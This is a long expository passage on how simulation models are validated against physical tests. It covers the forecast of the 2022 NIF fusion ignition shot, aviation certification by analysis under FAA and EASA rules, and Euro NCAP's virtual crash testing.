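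### How measurements corrected the models

Detailed simulations of the 2009–2012 experiments overestimated the energy by a factor of three to ten, even when modellers ran them after a shot and knew exactly what had happened. The most detailed three-dimensional simulations had the same problem, which suggested model-form error.

Later experiments revealed several effects that the earlier simulations had left out or underestimated, including a disturbance from the target's own support. The shelf bracket model had a similar flaw, because it assumed a perfectly rigid fixing to the wall. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that Livermore scientists added these effects to their model of a shot from March 2012. The best earlier two-dimensional simulations had given fifteen times the measured output, and the new three-dimensional one gave 1.5 times. This was a large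 improvement, but only in explaining a result that was already known.

The experiments continued, and *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* counts more than 120 attempts over eight years, none of which ignited. The attempts gave modellers many more results to check their work against, while the laboratory improved its instruments and targets. In August 2021 one shot produced 1.35 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser energy. Repeat shots showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small variations in the target and the laser.

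Engineers then raised the laser's energy to 2.05 MJ, and designers made the target more tolerant of defects. The shot of 5 December 2022 produced about 3.1 MJ (Abu-Shawareb 2024). According to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, the designers used traditional methods to design the experiment and machine learning only to predict its outcome.

The pessimists were also wrong. In 2016, Bodner told AIP that the government's review vindicated the 1995 prediction. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put current estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition at roughly 5 to 10 MJ, up from an original prediction of 1 MJ. Five months later, an experiment achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ.

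So for the improved targets of 2022, the early estimate of 1 MJ was too low by at most a factor of about two. Yet the 2012 experiments had fallen short by a factor of ten. Near a threshold like ignition, a modest error in estimating what a design needs can cause a huge error in its predicted output. Between the shots of August 2021 and December 2022, laser energy rose by 8% and fusion output by more than 130%, though changes to the target also contributed. The 80% margin in laser energy that had looked generous in 1997 gave less protection than expected, because ignition also required other conditions to be right.

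### How the team made the 2022 forecast

The forecast came from a Livermore group that included Brian Spears and Kelli Humbird and calls its method "cognitive simulation". According to Kustowski and colleagues, members of the same group, a standard model starts with about 30,000 simulations that vary eight inputs, most of which represent ways a real shot can fall short of the ideal. The team trains a neural-network surrogate on the results because the next step takes about a million calculations.

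On its own, the surrogate would repeat every mistake in the simulations. Spears, quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), says that such a network "knows exactly what the model's software code knows". The team therefore worked backwards from measurements of the August 2021 shot and its repeats to the combinations of faults that would explain them. It used these to estimate how much the faults vary from one shot to the next.

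The team then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the surrogate to fit them, and fed it the same pattern of faults. This gave a probability for each possible energy. The chance of ignition was the total probability of energies above 2.05 MJ.

This last step assumes that the new design will have much the same faults as the old one, in much the same proportions. This is reasonable for a similar target and 8% more laser energy. It would have been much harder to defend in 2009, when modellers were extrapolating from a laser with a fifteenth of the energy. By 2022, recent measurements under similar conditions had shown roughly how the simulations differed from reality, so the simulations could be useful even if some of their physics was still wrong.

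*New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, 2021) describes an earlier method from the same group that combined simulations with experimental data and reduced prediction errors from as much as 110% to less than 7%. But according to the announcement of a talk at Imperial College London, the December 2022 forecast was the first time the modellers had given such a probability before a shot, so they had no track record for this kind of forecast.

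### Was the forecast 50% or 74%?

The team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the chance of ignition as 50.2%, and Kustowski and colleagues give 48%. The figures for the earlier August 2021 design differ more, at 17.3% and 7%, but in both accounts the new design had a much better chance.

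The higher figure of 74% comes from the team's August 2025 paper in *Science*. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that the analysis took more than 30 million hours of processor time, and that later changes to the model's physics had improved its predictions from 50% to 70%. The team therefore seems to have recalculated the odds as 74% when it already knew the result. The model did predict ignition "days ahead" of the shot, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says, but its forecast then was close to even odds.

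The difference matters because, as with any calibration, agreement with an already known result is weak evidence for the model. The revised model may well be better, but confirming that requires new shots.

### What one success can show

A single shot cannot refute a 50% forecast, since success and failure fit it equally well, but it is more informative for comparing forecasters. Suppose a sceptic had given ignition a 10% chance. The Livermore team gave it five times that probability, so the successful shot should multiply the odds that the team's model is better than the sceptic's by five. This is substantial evidence against anyone who still thought ignition very unlikely.

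The 2022 success would favor a model that had given ignition a 95% chance over the Livermore team's model, which gave it 50%, by nearly two to one (0.95/0.50), so it is not evidence against optimistic models. The 2012 codes, which predicted ignition too readily, would probably have predicted this success too. The new model looks better than those codes mainly because it also gave the August 2021 design a low chance. But the team had fitted the model to that shot and its repeats, so the low figure was not a forecast.

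The predicted energy is a better test than the yes-or-no prediction of ignition, because a model could be right about ignition and badly wrong about the output. Spears recalled that the measured 3.15 MJ fell towards the upper end of the range to which the model had given a 50% probability. This is encouraging, especially compared with errors of three to ten times a decade earlier. Still, a result should fall in that range only half the time, and a very wide range would include almost any result.

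A longer record of forecasts would provide stronger evidence. Suppose one model gives each shot a 74% chance of ignition, another gives 50%, and the first is right. Each shot multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.48 if it ignites and by 0.52 if it doesn't, a geometric average of about 1.13 per shot. Starting from even odds, it would take about 25 shots to reach 20 to 1. Humbird told Gizmodo that the facility can make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so the team could collect this evidence in roughly a year by publishing a forecast before each one. Scoring the predicted energies as well would probably make it quicker.

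The team continued forecasting. After the first success, Humbird had said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and hoped to test the method on the next several experiments. By November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues were reporting that later shots with the same laser energy had validated the predictions, though in the abstract of their talk they described those shots more cautiously, as beginning to "form a validation set".

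They also presented forecasts for three designs that nobody had yet fired. For one, the middle half of the predicted energies ran from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ, and for another from 6.0 to 9.9 MJ. These forecasts are a stronger test than the first one because they commit the team to particular energy ranges for designs that differ from those already tested. If the ranges are well calibrated, about half of all such results should fall outside them.

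Kustowski and colleagues suggest that their method could also inform decisions about upgrading the facility and about the targets for future fusion power plants. Good forecasts at 2.05 MJ would be weaker evidence for those decisions, because a much more powerful laser would again take the modellers well beyond their measurements, where faults that hardly matter today could become important.

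## When do aviation regulators accept analysis in place of a test?

Aviation regulators who accept a calculation in place of a test have to decide whether to trust it without seeing a measured result. They mostly accept one when the design closely resembles one that engineers have already tested. A manufacturer can often calculate the strength of a thicker version of a proven wing, and a company that mounts an antenna on a certified airliner can calculate whether the antenna will make the aircraft vibrate. For a new kind of wing, or for flight close to a stall, regulators still want measurements.

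Manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the manoeuvres that certification requires, the Stanford aerospace professor Juan Alonso told Keith Button for a 2022 article in *Aerospace America*. They also test structures on the ground by loading them, sometimes until they break.

### The rule on proof of structure

An airliner's structure must carry its limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry its ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, without breaking. In Button's example, a wing that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity in flight must withstand 3.75 times the force of gravity in the test rig.

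In the United States, section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, requires a manufacturer to show structural compliance for every critical loading condition. The manufacturer may use structural analysis only for the kinds of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". For anything else, it must run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to the required levels. The rule's intent has stayed the same since the early 1940s, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on compliance, *Proof of Structure* (2014), so the condition on using analysis is older than finite element analysis.

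The rule for large helicopters, *Proof of structure* in the eCFR, has almost the same wording, and a European rule follows the same logic. *CS 25.301 Loads*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires engineers to validate their methods of calculating loads by measurements in flight unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

The American rule ties a method's reliability to a kind of structure because a program can be accurate for one kind and inaccurate for another. A finite element program that has matched tests of many aluminium wings may not model how a composite skin peels away from its stiffeners. A test of a similar composite wing would probably reveal this model-form error.

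The FAA asks manufacturers to put each structure into one of three classes, and to justify any claim that it resembles a tested one.

| Class | Relation to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different materials, geometry or load paths | Calculation, plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable materials and design concepts | Calculation validated by old tests, plus limited new ones |
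| Derivative | Nearly identical materials, concepts and stress levels | Calculation validated by old tests |

If an aircraft becomes heavier and its maker thickens some parts and enlarges the fasteners to match, the old tests may be enough, as long as the layout and materials stay much the same. Changing the spacing of the wing's ribs may require extensive changes to the finite element model, and the FAA may want more tests.

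Calculation supplies much of the evidence even for a new structure. A large aircraft has too many critical loading conditions to test every one, and an ultimate-load test often bends the specimen permanently. Engineers therefore test a few conditions and use the measurements to validate a model that covers the rest. The FAA considers finite element models of complex modern structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them, and it still examines such models case by case. Its *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2025) says that using one as proof of strength may require an issue paper, a document that settles how the manufacturer will show compliance.

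### Two wings that corrected the calculations

In February 2006 Airbus loaded the wings of an A380 test airframe until one broke. It failed at 1.45 times limit load, about 3% short of the required 1.5. An error of a few per cent is very good for a calculation of when a huge new structure will break, but it was larger than the design's margin over the required load.

Airbus reinforced the wing, adding about 30 kilograms, and used measurements from the broken test wing to correct its calculations. European and American regulators certified the aircraft that December based on the corrected analysis, without asking Airbus to break a second full-size wing.

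Boeing's 787, whose wings and fuselage are largely composite, had a more local problem. In May 2009, a ground test damaged the join between wing and body before reaching ultimate load. The calculations had underestimated the stress there. Boeing postponed the first flight, reinforced the join and repeated the test in November, and the aircraft flew in December. The test airframe withstood ultimate load in March 2010, and the FAA certified the 787 in August 2011.

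Airbus could show by calculation that its repair worked, whereas Boeing tested again. The FAA's later guidance allows either approach. After a failure below ultimate load, whether more testing is needed depends on how well engineers understand the failure and how far the test can validate their analysis. Engineers have less to explain when a wing breaks close to the predicted load than when damage appears at a join that was safe according to the model.

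The FAA also wants manufacturers to investigate any mismatch between test and calculation, even if the specimen holds. This matters because manufacturers will use the same model for later versions of the aircraft. If the model is wrong about why a wing passed its test, that wing is safe for now, but engineers could get wrong results when they use the model to analyze a heavier variant.

### An antenna housing, step by step

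Airliners with internet service often carry an antenna on top of the fuselage under a streamlined housing. The generic housing described by Bekemeyer and colleagues is about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high. A housing of this size can disturb the air enough to shake itself, the fuselage or the tail.

Section 25.251 of the airworthiness rules normally requires a flight test to show that the aircraft is free from excessive vibration up to its dive speed, which is well above any speed that airlines use. In cruise, the aircraft must also be free from perceptible buffeting up to its maximum operating speed. The generic airliner that Bekemeyer and colleagues use cruises at Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound) and has a maximum operating speed of Mach 0.89 and a dive speed of Mach 0.96.

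The FAA has accepted CFD as evidence of equivalent safety for such housings, including ones on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, neither case combined the airflow calculation with a structural one. EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024), the European version of the procedure, sets out in detail what an applicant has to do.

The applicant starts from the original aircraft's flight tests and has to show only that the housing does not invalidate them. The simplest way is to show that the housing is similar to ones EASA has already approved, taking into account size, shape, position and aircraft speed.

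The applicant must next show that the CFD program can predict whether shock waves form around the housing, their strength and position, and how much of the flow separates from the surface. To validate the program, the applicant compares its predictions with measurements from a similar aircraft and housing at speeds up to the dive speed. EASA prefers flight measurements but may accept suitable wind tunnel measurements. EASA must agree to the test cases in advance, which prevents an applicant from choosing only those where the program did well. The applicant must also show that the people running the program are qualified to interpret the results.

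If the simulated housing produces no shocks and no separation, EASA also requires the applicant to run the program on another configuration that does produce them, and to compare the results with measurements. This check helps show whether the flow is really smooth or the program is unable to predict such effects.

The applicant then identifies the critical flight conditions and analyses them in detail. It must justify every simplification, such as leaving out small gaps or the fairings under the wing flaps. It also estimates, usually from the CFD results, how the structure would respond to the disturbed air. Once EASA accepts both the validation and the analysis, the applicant does not have to fly to the maximum operating speed to check for buffeting, or to the dive speed to check for vibration. Alternatively, it can fly up to the maximum operating speed and use the calculations to extrapolate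 to the dive speed.

EASA has widened this route gradually. During consultation on an earlier version, Boeing asked EASA to include any external modification that might cause vibration. EASA refused in *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)* because it wanted to limit the route to modest changes away from the wings and control surfaces. It also still wanted a flight to the maximum operating speed to check for buffeting. The 2024 version lets analysis replace that flight, and EASA may now agree to other fairings case by case.

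Embraer objected during the same consultation that the analysis could be more burdensome than the test. It argued that for a manufacturer with its own test pilots, a flight to the dive speed costs and risks little more than a flight to the maximum operating speed, while validating complex calculations takes a lot of work. EASA did not dispute this, but replied that it wanted to help applicants who can't conduct experimental flights outside the normal operating range, and that others could still fly the test. Faster simulation would not fully answer Embraer's objection, since much of the burden is in the validation.

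The American procedure also depends on whether the original flight tests remain valid. If the modification might have changed their results, the applicant must demonstrate compliance directly again. According to the FAA (2026), small blade antennas and bumps less than an inch high generally need no new finding if they are in harmless positions on the fuselage. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules for large aircraft under which applicants would need fewer exemptions and equivalent-safety findings.

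Problems can still appear after approval. In July 2018 EASA ordered inspections of A330s and A340s that carried one approved type of antenna housing. After reports of loud noise in the rear cabin, inspectors found that a smaller antenna behind the housing, part of the emergency locator transmitter, had worked loose and the fuselage skin around it had cracked. EASA's *Fuselage* (2019) suggests that a vortex from the housing was shaking the smaller antenna, and warns that the damage could lead to a loss of cabin pressure. Airbus moved the antenna out of the vortex. FlightGlobal reports that the A220 had a similar problem, and that on one aircraft the locator antenna broke off and struck the fin.

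EASA does not say whether CFD helped get the A330 housing approved, so this case is not clear evidence against calculation. A short flight test could also have missed the problem, because vibration can take many flights to crack metal. But a small antenna is the kind of detail modellers leave out to simplify the geometry, and a simulation without the antenna could not have predicted that it would come loose.

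### Seats and derivative aircraft

Seat makers also use certification by analysis. Regulators require dynamic tests in which a seat holding a crash-test dummy decelerates suddenly. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024) allows makers to certify seats with computer models if dynamic tests have validated the models.

In slides on an earlier edition of this guidance, the FAA (2012) gave two uses for such a model. It can identify the most critical seat or installation in a family, which the maker then tests, or it can show that a modified version of a tested baseline seat complies. An error in the first use is easy to overlook, because the wrongly chosen seat may pass its sled test while a weaker seat in the family is never tested.

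Manufacturers can make the same kind of argument for parts of a new version of an aircraft. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that virtual tests had begun to replace some physical ones for new versions of certified aircraft, where the new version resembled the original and the manufacturer had validated its model with flight and ground tests. EASA looks at changes to the structure, materials and systems, and at any extension of the permitted speeds, altitudes and temperatures. It also considers its past experience with the applicant and the software.

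Doeland acknowledged that deciding where physical tests should begin is difficult and takes engineering judgement. The need for additional tests becomes more apparent, Doeland said, "the further you move away from where you are comfortable with." The nuclear laboratories face the same difficulty when they decide how far a warhead can depart from a tested design, but aviation regulators can ask for another test when they are unsure.

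EASA also lacks the resources to examine every simulation program. Doeland reasoned that widely used programs are probably well vetted, because some of their many users would notice a fault, and was more concerned about software that a company develops for its own use. This argument is good for programming errors but weaker for model-form error, because many programs use the same approximate equations and can all be wrong in the same conditions.

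### Why flight near the stall still needs a test

The clearest example of such a shared error occurs near the stall. A wing produces more lift as its front edge tilts up into the oncoming air, until the airflow separates from the upper surface. Lift then falls and the wing stalls. A wing's maximum lift determines how slowly the aircraft can fly, and therefore its take-off speeds and the runway length it needs. Manufacturers have to prove these figures to regulators.

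Engineers usually calculate airflow with the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes method (RANS), which solves for the average flow and approximates the effect of turbulent eddies with a model. RANS works well where the air follows the surface, but is much less reliable where the flow separates from it and large eddies matter most. Large eddy simulation (LES) calculates the larger eddies and approximates only the smallest.

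Alonso told Button in 2022 that RANS and LES predictions of maximum lift, used to calculate minimum take-off speed, would differ by 10 to 15%, and that LES would be more accurate. Research groups had compared the methods that January at the fourth High Lift Prediction Workshop by calculating the flow around the same model airliner. Near maximum lift, LES and related methods generally agreed better with wind-tunnel measurements than RANS did.

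An error of this size matters because it raises the speed an aircraft needs to take off. Lift is proportional to the lift coefficient C (a measure of how much lift the wing produces at a given speed) and to the square of the speed, so the minimum speed for a given weight is proportional to 1/√C. If the true maximum of C is 10% below the calculated one, the aircraft has to fly 1/√0.90 = 1.054 times as fast, and if it is 15% below, 1.085 times as fast. A pilot who expected to leave the ground at 120 knots would need another 6 to 10 knots. At constant acceleration, the distance needed to reach take-off speed grows with the square of that speed, so it would be 11 to 18% longer.

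RANS can still be adequate for an antenna housing, because the applicant mainly wants to show that shocks and separation remain slight, and can run a flight test if they don't. Near the stall, however, separation is certain and the manufacturer needs an accurate number.

LES takes much more computing than RANS. In 2022, a RANS calculation of a complete airliner in cruise took two to four hours on 500 processor cores, or 1,000 to 2,000 core-hours. LES took about ten times as long and gave the same answer, because the flow in cruise is smooth. For extreme manoeuvres, where the extra accuracy is useful, Alonso said an LES of the whole aircraft would need 10,000 to 100,000 cores to finish in a reasonable time.

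In 2022, Alonso predicted that LES would need no more computing time than RANS within five to ten years. He expected much of the saving to come from graphics processors, which he thought could easily be 30 times faster than ordinary processors once programmers had rewritten the codes. LES takes ten times as much computing as RANS in cruise, so that speed-up would make it faster than RANS, at least if RANS still ran on ordinary processors. Flight near the stall needs bigger calculations, and uncertainty quantification needs many simulations. Alonso thought certification by analysis would become exciting when engineers could routinely run 100,000 simulations, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. Even if each took only as much computing as a RANS simulation of cruise did in 2022, together they would take 100 to 200 million core-hours.

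Even if large-eddy simulation comes to need far less computing power, engineers will still have to compare its results with measurements of separated flow on similar aircraft. Most of those measurements come from the kind of tests engineers hope to avoid.

### The G650 and the value of simulating first

A fatal test flight in April 2011 shows that simulation can be useful near the stall even when it is not accurate enough to replace a test. A Gulfstream G650 business jet was taking off from Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine deliberately set to idle. Gulfstream wanted to certify the aircraft for runways as short as 6,000 feet (1,800 metres), which required a low take-off safety speed. This is the speed at which the aircraft can climb away safely if an engine fails when it is too late to stop the take-off.

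The jet rose a few feet, and then the outer part of its right wing stalled. The wingtip struck the runway, and the aircraft slid off, hit a concrete structure and burned. All four people on board died.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had not validated its target speeds "using a simulation or physics-based dynamic analysis". The board concluded that, with such an analysis, Gulfstream could have recognized that the pilot could not take off safely at the target speed. In its accident report, the board also criticized the company for not properly investigating earlier test flights in which the aircraft had rolled without any command from the pilot. Gulfstream therefore had relevant measurements as well as the option of simulating.

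A simulation used in this way can be less accurate than one that replaces a test, because it only has to give reason to doubt the target speed before a crew tries to fly it. A false alarm loses the programme some time, whereas a wrong answer in a certification calculation could put an unsafe aircraft into service. Even so, a simulation might not have revealed the problem, since an overestimate of the wing's maximum lift could have made the target speed look achievable.

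Supporters of certification by analysis also hope to avoid dangerous test flights. This would probably save few lives, so time and money are stronger reasons for using analysis. According to Button, the G650 crash was still, eleven years later, the most recent fatal accident in certification tests of an airliner or business jet.

### How much flying could analysis remove?

Rob Gregg, chief aerodynamicist of Boeing's commercial airplanes division, told Button that analysis could eventually replace 50% of the flight conditions in a certification programme. He also expected it to cover situations that test pilots could hardly attempt, such as the failure of several engines. If every condition took equally long to fly, removing half would save six to nine months of a programme that now takes 12 to 18. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because conditions with smooth, well-understood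 airflow are the easiest to calculate, and the difficult ones near the stall would still have to be flown.

It is also unclear how accurate a simulation must be before it can replace a flight. Alonso said that as a passenger he would want proof to "four to five nines" (a probability of at least 99.99%) that an aircraft meets its safety threshold. He also said that a simulation used for certification need only be as good as the flight test it replaces. These standards are very different. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, and no manufacturer repeats a flight test that often. The second standard is more reasonable, but applying it requires estimating how wrong a flight test can be.

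Regulators seldom have such an estimate. Bekemeyer and colleagues admit that today's certification process contains many uncertainties that nobody has quantified. Decades of experience show that it nevertheless produces safe aircraft. That record is good evidence for the whole process, including its flight tests and safety factors, but weaker evidence for a process with half of the flight conditions removed, because some of those flights may have caught errors that the calculations missed.

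Bekemeyer and colleagues have organized a public exercise to develop better methods, with results due at a conference in January 2027. Teams add the generic antenna housing to a model airliner designed by NASA. They calculate the air pressure on the housing at speeds up to Mach 0.96, then the forces at nine attachment points and the reserve factor of each connection. They must also estimate the total uncertainty in their answers and explain how they estimated it.

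The organizers deliberately chose an easy structure. Approved methods for calculating the strength of antenna installations already exist, and the exercise leaves out bird strikes, which often determine how strong the housing must be. Estimating the uncertainty is harder, because teams will have measurements for only some flight conditions and must estimate the model-form error in the others. If two teams report uncertainty ranges that don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong, but teams whose ranges overlap may still share an error. Only new measurements of the housing would expose it, and in mid-2025 the organizers had no firm commitment from anyone to make them.

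The exercise's organizers left out the question of how much confidence a regulator should demand, because it needs much more discussion with the authorities. General guidance is also unfinished. EASA proposed a memorandum on structural modelling and simulation in July 2020, and Bekemeyer and colleagues still listed it as a proposal five years later.

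## How much crash testing has moved to the computer?

Carmakers simulate crashes throughout the development of a car, but official testing still consists mostly of crashing real ones. European law accepts simulation for mirrors, steps and even bus rollovers, but apparently not for the main crash tests of cars. Euro NCAP, which has published safety ratings of new cars since 1997, began awarding points in 2026 for how well a car protects its occupants in simulated crashes. It uses the simulations mainly to cover more body sizes, speeds and angles than it could afford to test physically.

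### Development and the law

Car engineers have used simulation for many years to improve designs with fewer physical crashes, according to Klug, Ressi and colleagues in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*. The engineers do this work in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many prototypes it has saved. Klug and colleagues say simulation is still uncommon in regulation and consumer ratings.

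Before a maker can sell a new type of car in Europe, an authority has to approve it. Under the type-approval law of the European Union (2024), the maker may simulate a test instead of running it if the authority agrees and the test is on a list. The UK government's copy of the list, *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods by a Manufacturer*, has 19 entries. Most concern geometry or simple loads, such as the view in a mirror, the area that a wiper sweeps or the strength of a door latch. The only crash of a complete vehicle on the list is the rollover test for large buses, so frontal, side and pole crashes of cars are not included. The European Commission can amend the list, and the current EU version may differ from the UK copy.

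Even for the listed tests, someone must run a physical test and show that the model gives comparable results. The maker must also report any later change to the model or software that could invalidate the comparison, and give the test service access to the software on request.

In the United States, makers certify their own cars and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so (Federal Register, 2020). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applies its crash-test procedures to its own compliance tests, and makers need not design vehicles that can undergo those tests, according to the summary in Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration December 21, 2020* (2020). This implies that a maker can certify a car on other evidence, including simulation. But NHTSA may later crash-test the car, and a failure can lead to a recall, so makers have good reason to test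 first. Open Road Law Blog's *NHTSA Makes a U-Turn on AV Regulation in Latest Notice of Interpretation* (2021) reports that for some automated vehicles, NHTSA might have independent laboratories check compliance by simulation.

### What Euro NCAP still crashes

Euro NCAP first used simulation in 2009, to help set up physical tests of systems that deploy to protect pedestrians, such as pop-up bonnets. Ten years later it formed a group to extend simulation to people inside the car. The group started with far-side crashes, in which a blow to the passenger's side throws the driver across the car. Euro NCAP's *Virtual Far Side Simulation & Assessment Protocol* (2023) required carmakers to submit simulations of these crashes from 2024, but Euro NCAP only monitored the results. It began scoring them in 2026, when it also added simulated frontal crashes.

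The group left out full-scale crashes to limit complexity, according to Klug, Schachner and colleagues in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing*. Carmakers simulate a sled test instead. In a physical sled test, technicians fit seats, belts, airbags and dummies into a reinforced bodyshell, mount it on a sled, and accelerate the sled to imitate the passenger compartment's motion in a crash. The bodyshell does not crumple, so the simulation need not predict how metal folds and tears. This makes the simulation easier, since fracture is one of the areas where Oberkampf and colleagues had least confidence in extrapolating from past agreement between simulation and experiment.

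Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) assigns 40 of the 100 points for crash protection, and the *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) assigns 35. The other 25 are for rear impacts and for protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

| Part of the rating | Physical tests | Simulations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, offset barrier at 50 km/h | Full-scale crash | None required | 20 |
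| Frontal, full-width barrier at 35 km/h | Full-scale crash | None required | 10 |
| Frontal sled cases at 50 and 56 km/h | Both, on a sled | Both, to validate the model | 5 |
| Frontal variations, two at 35 km/h and one at 56 km/h | None | All three | 5 |
| Side, moving barrier at 60 km/h | Full-scale crash | None required | 15 |
| Side, pole at 32 km/h | Full-scale crash | None required | 12, including 2 for contact between occupants |
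| Far side, two standard cases | One of them, on a sled | Both | 4 |
| Far side, six variations | One of them, on a sled | All six | 4 |

Simulations therefore determine up to 13 of the 100 points, 5 for frontal crashes and 8 for far-side crashes. In far-side crashes, Euro NCAP scores even the standard cases on the simulated result and uses the sled tests to check it. The true figure is slightly lower than 13 because 1.25 of the frontal points are for the lower legs, and makers currently receive those by default unless a dummy's lower leg exceeds a limit in a physical test.

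In 2026, Euro NCAP replaced one full-scale crash, in which the car hit a rigid wall at 50 km/h, with a physical crash at 35 km/h rather than a simulation. According to Ellway, Sandner and colleagues in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, regulation now requires the 50 km/h crash anyway. The slower crash is meant to encourage belts and airbags that adapt to milder impacts. Euro NCAP also based one of two new frontal sled tests on the 50 km/h crash, so physical testing of frontal crashes increased.

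The frontal variations extend the rating to people and speeds it would otherwise miss. Ellway and colleagues say makers design restraints mainly for a mid-sized man. The new cases put dummies of a small woman, a mid-sized man and a large man in the front seats at three speeds. Ellway and colleagues say these combinations are covered with sleds and simulations because of the cost of full-scale crashes.

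Simulation has come closest to replacing physical tests in far-side crash ratings. The rating previously used two standard sled tests, one imitating a barrier impact and the other a pole impact. Carmakers now simulate both, along with six variations in angle and seat height, and run only two of the eight cases on a sled, so one of the standard cases is no longer physically tested. The rating still uses two sled tests, but it covers four times as many cases.

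### How a simulated crash earns points

The maker first has to show that its digital dummy behaves like the physical one. For the side-impact dummy, this means matching its mass, dimensions and range of movement, then its behaviour in tests of the neck and lower spine, and finally its response in sled tests on a simplified seat.

Next, the maker simulates all the cases with its own model of the car. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires the maker to upload the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. Euro NCAP then checks for signs of a faulty calculation. One check is that any artificial mass engineers add to speed up the simulation normally stays below 5% of the model's total mass. Another is that the dummy's hip moves less than a centimetre vertically in the first 5 milliseconds, because a larger movement would suggest that the dummy was badly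 seated.

Once Euro NCAP accepts the simulations, it issues a reference number. In the sled tests, the maker displays this number on the sled in view of the cameras, which shows that the filmed tests came after the predictions.

Euro NCAP then compares simulation and test in two ways. An international standard scores the similarity of two curves from 0 to 1, and the score must exceed 0.5 for the most important sensors, such as those that measure the acceleration of the head. Euro NCAP also compares measures of injury. If T is the value in the test, S the simulated value and L the limit at which the car scores nothing, the condition is

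|T/L − S/L| < 0.30,

and it applies only where T is at least half of L.

This is a generous tolerance. In the 50 km/h frontal case, the driver's chest earns full marks if it compresses by less than 20 millimetres and none at 42. Suppose the test gives 30 millimetres, which earns 40% of the marks. The simulated value may differ by up to 0.30 × 42 = 12.6 millimetres, so a simulation that predicted 18 millimetres, which would earn full marks, would satisfy the condition. The comparison of curves might still reject that simulation, but it requires a score of only 0.5, and the standard does not call agreement "fair" below 0.58. Klug and colleagues explain that the thresholds had to be strict enough to inspire trust, but also achievable with reasonable effort given the variation between repeated tests.

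If the comparison fails, the maker may try again only if it can show that the sled test conditions differed from those it simulated. It may then correct the starting positions of the dummy and belt, the initial shape of the seat cushion, and the acceleration of the sled, but nothing else in the model, including the materials and airbags. The simulated variations count only if the two checked cases pass. Otherwise, Euro NCAP scores only the frontal sled tests and the two standard far-side cases, all from physical results.

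Euro NCAP requires carmakers to submit their predictions before the tests, following Schwer's advice to keep measurements from modellers until they have finished. A carmaker therefore can't tune its model to the official result, but it can still run the same test privately beforehand. Carmakers are supposed to calibrate their models in advance, using evidence that includes earlier sled tests. A carmaker that knows which cases Euro NCAP will check can tune its model to those and leave it inaccurate elsewhere.

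For this reason, Euro NCAP has chosen the far-side sled tests at random since 2026. It picks one standard case and one variation, and one must represent a barrier impact and the other a pole impact. That leaves six possible pairs, and carmakers have to commit to results for all eight cases before they learn which pair will be tested. The check on the variation is weaker, because the 30% condition does not apply and Euro NCAP compares only the head's rotation and the car's acceleration. The frontal cases are still fixed in advance, but Klug and colleagues expect them to be selected at random by 2029.

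Euro NCAP also never receives the model, which protects the carmaker's trade secrets. Its rules require the carmaker to use the same model for every case, but Euro NCAP cannot directly confirm this. Physically testing a randomly chosen case partly addresses the problem, because a carmaker that had altered the model for some cases would risk having one of them tested.

### How well the simulations matched

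Before scoring any simulations, Euro NCAP tried the procedure on a few cars and physically tested many cases that it would later only simulate. Klug and colleagues report on far-side tests of two cars. For the main measurements of the dummy's motion, agreement between simulation and test averaged 0.61 to 0.65 for one car and 0.54 to 0.59 for the other, which was harder to model. Agreement was about as good for the variations as for the standard cases, except that for the second car it was lowest with the seat raised. In both simulation and testing, the driver's head moved furthest in a pole crash with the seat raised, but the simulation exaggerated the effect of seat height.

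The far-side rating sensibly depends mainly on how far the head moves, which varied by less than 2% in repeated physical tests of the same case. Euro NCAP also scores each variation by comparing its simulated head movement with that in the standard case, so errors that affect both alike tend to cancel. The simulations were worst at predicting how far the dummy's ribs moved. Laboratories certify those ribs at movements of at least 35 millimetres, but in these crashes they moved only about 10 millimetres, so neither the physical dummy nor its digital copy had been well tested in that range.

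The frontal trials in Europe used a small petrol or diesel SUV and a larger electric one. Klug and colleagues found acceptable agreement between the simulations and the physical tests for the head, chest and pelvis, but not for the lower legs. The simulations greatly overpredicted a measure of shin injury in one car and greatly underpredicted it in the other. Simulating the legs was also a problem in three trials in China. Klug and colleagues could not separate the possible causes of the errors, which were the digital dummy, the model of the footwell and variation between the physical tests. Euro NCAP therefore left the lower legs out of the simulated score.

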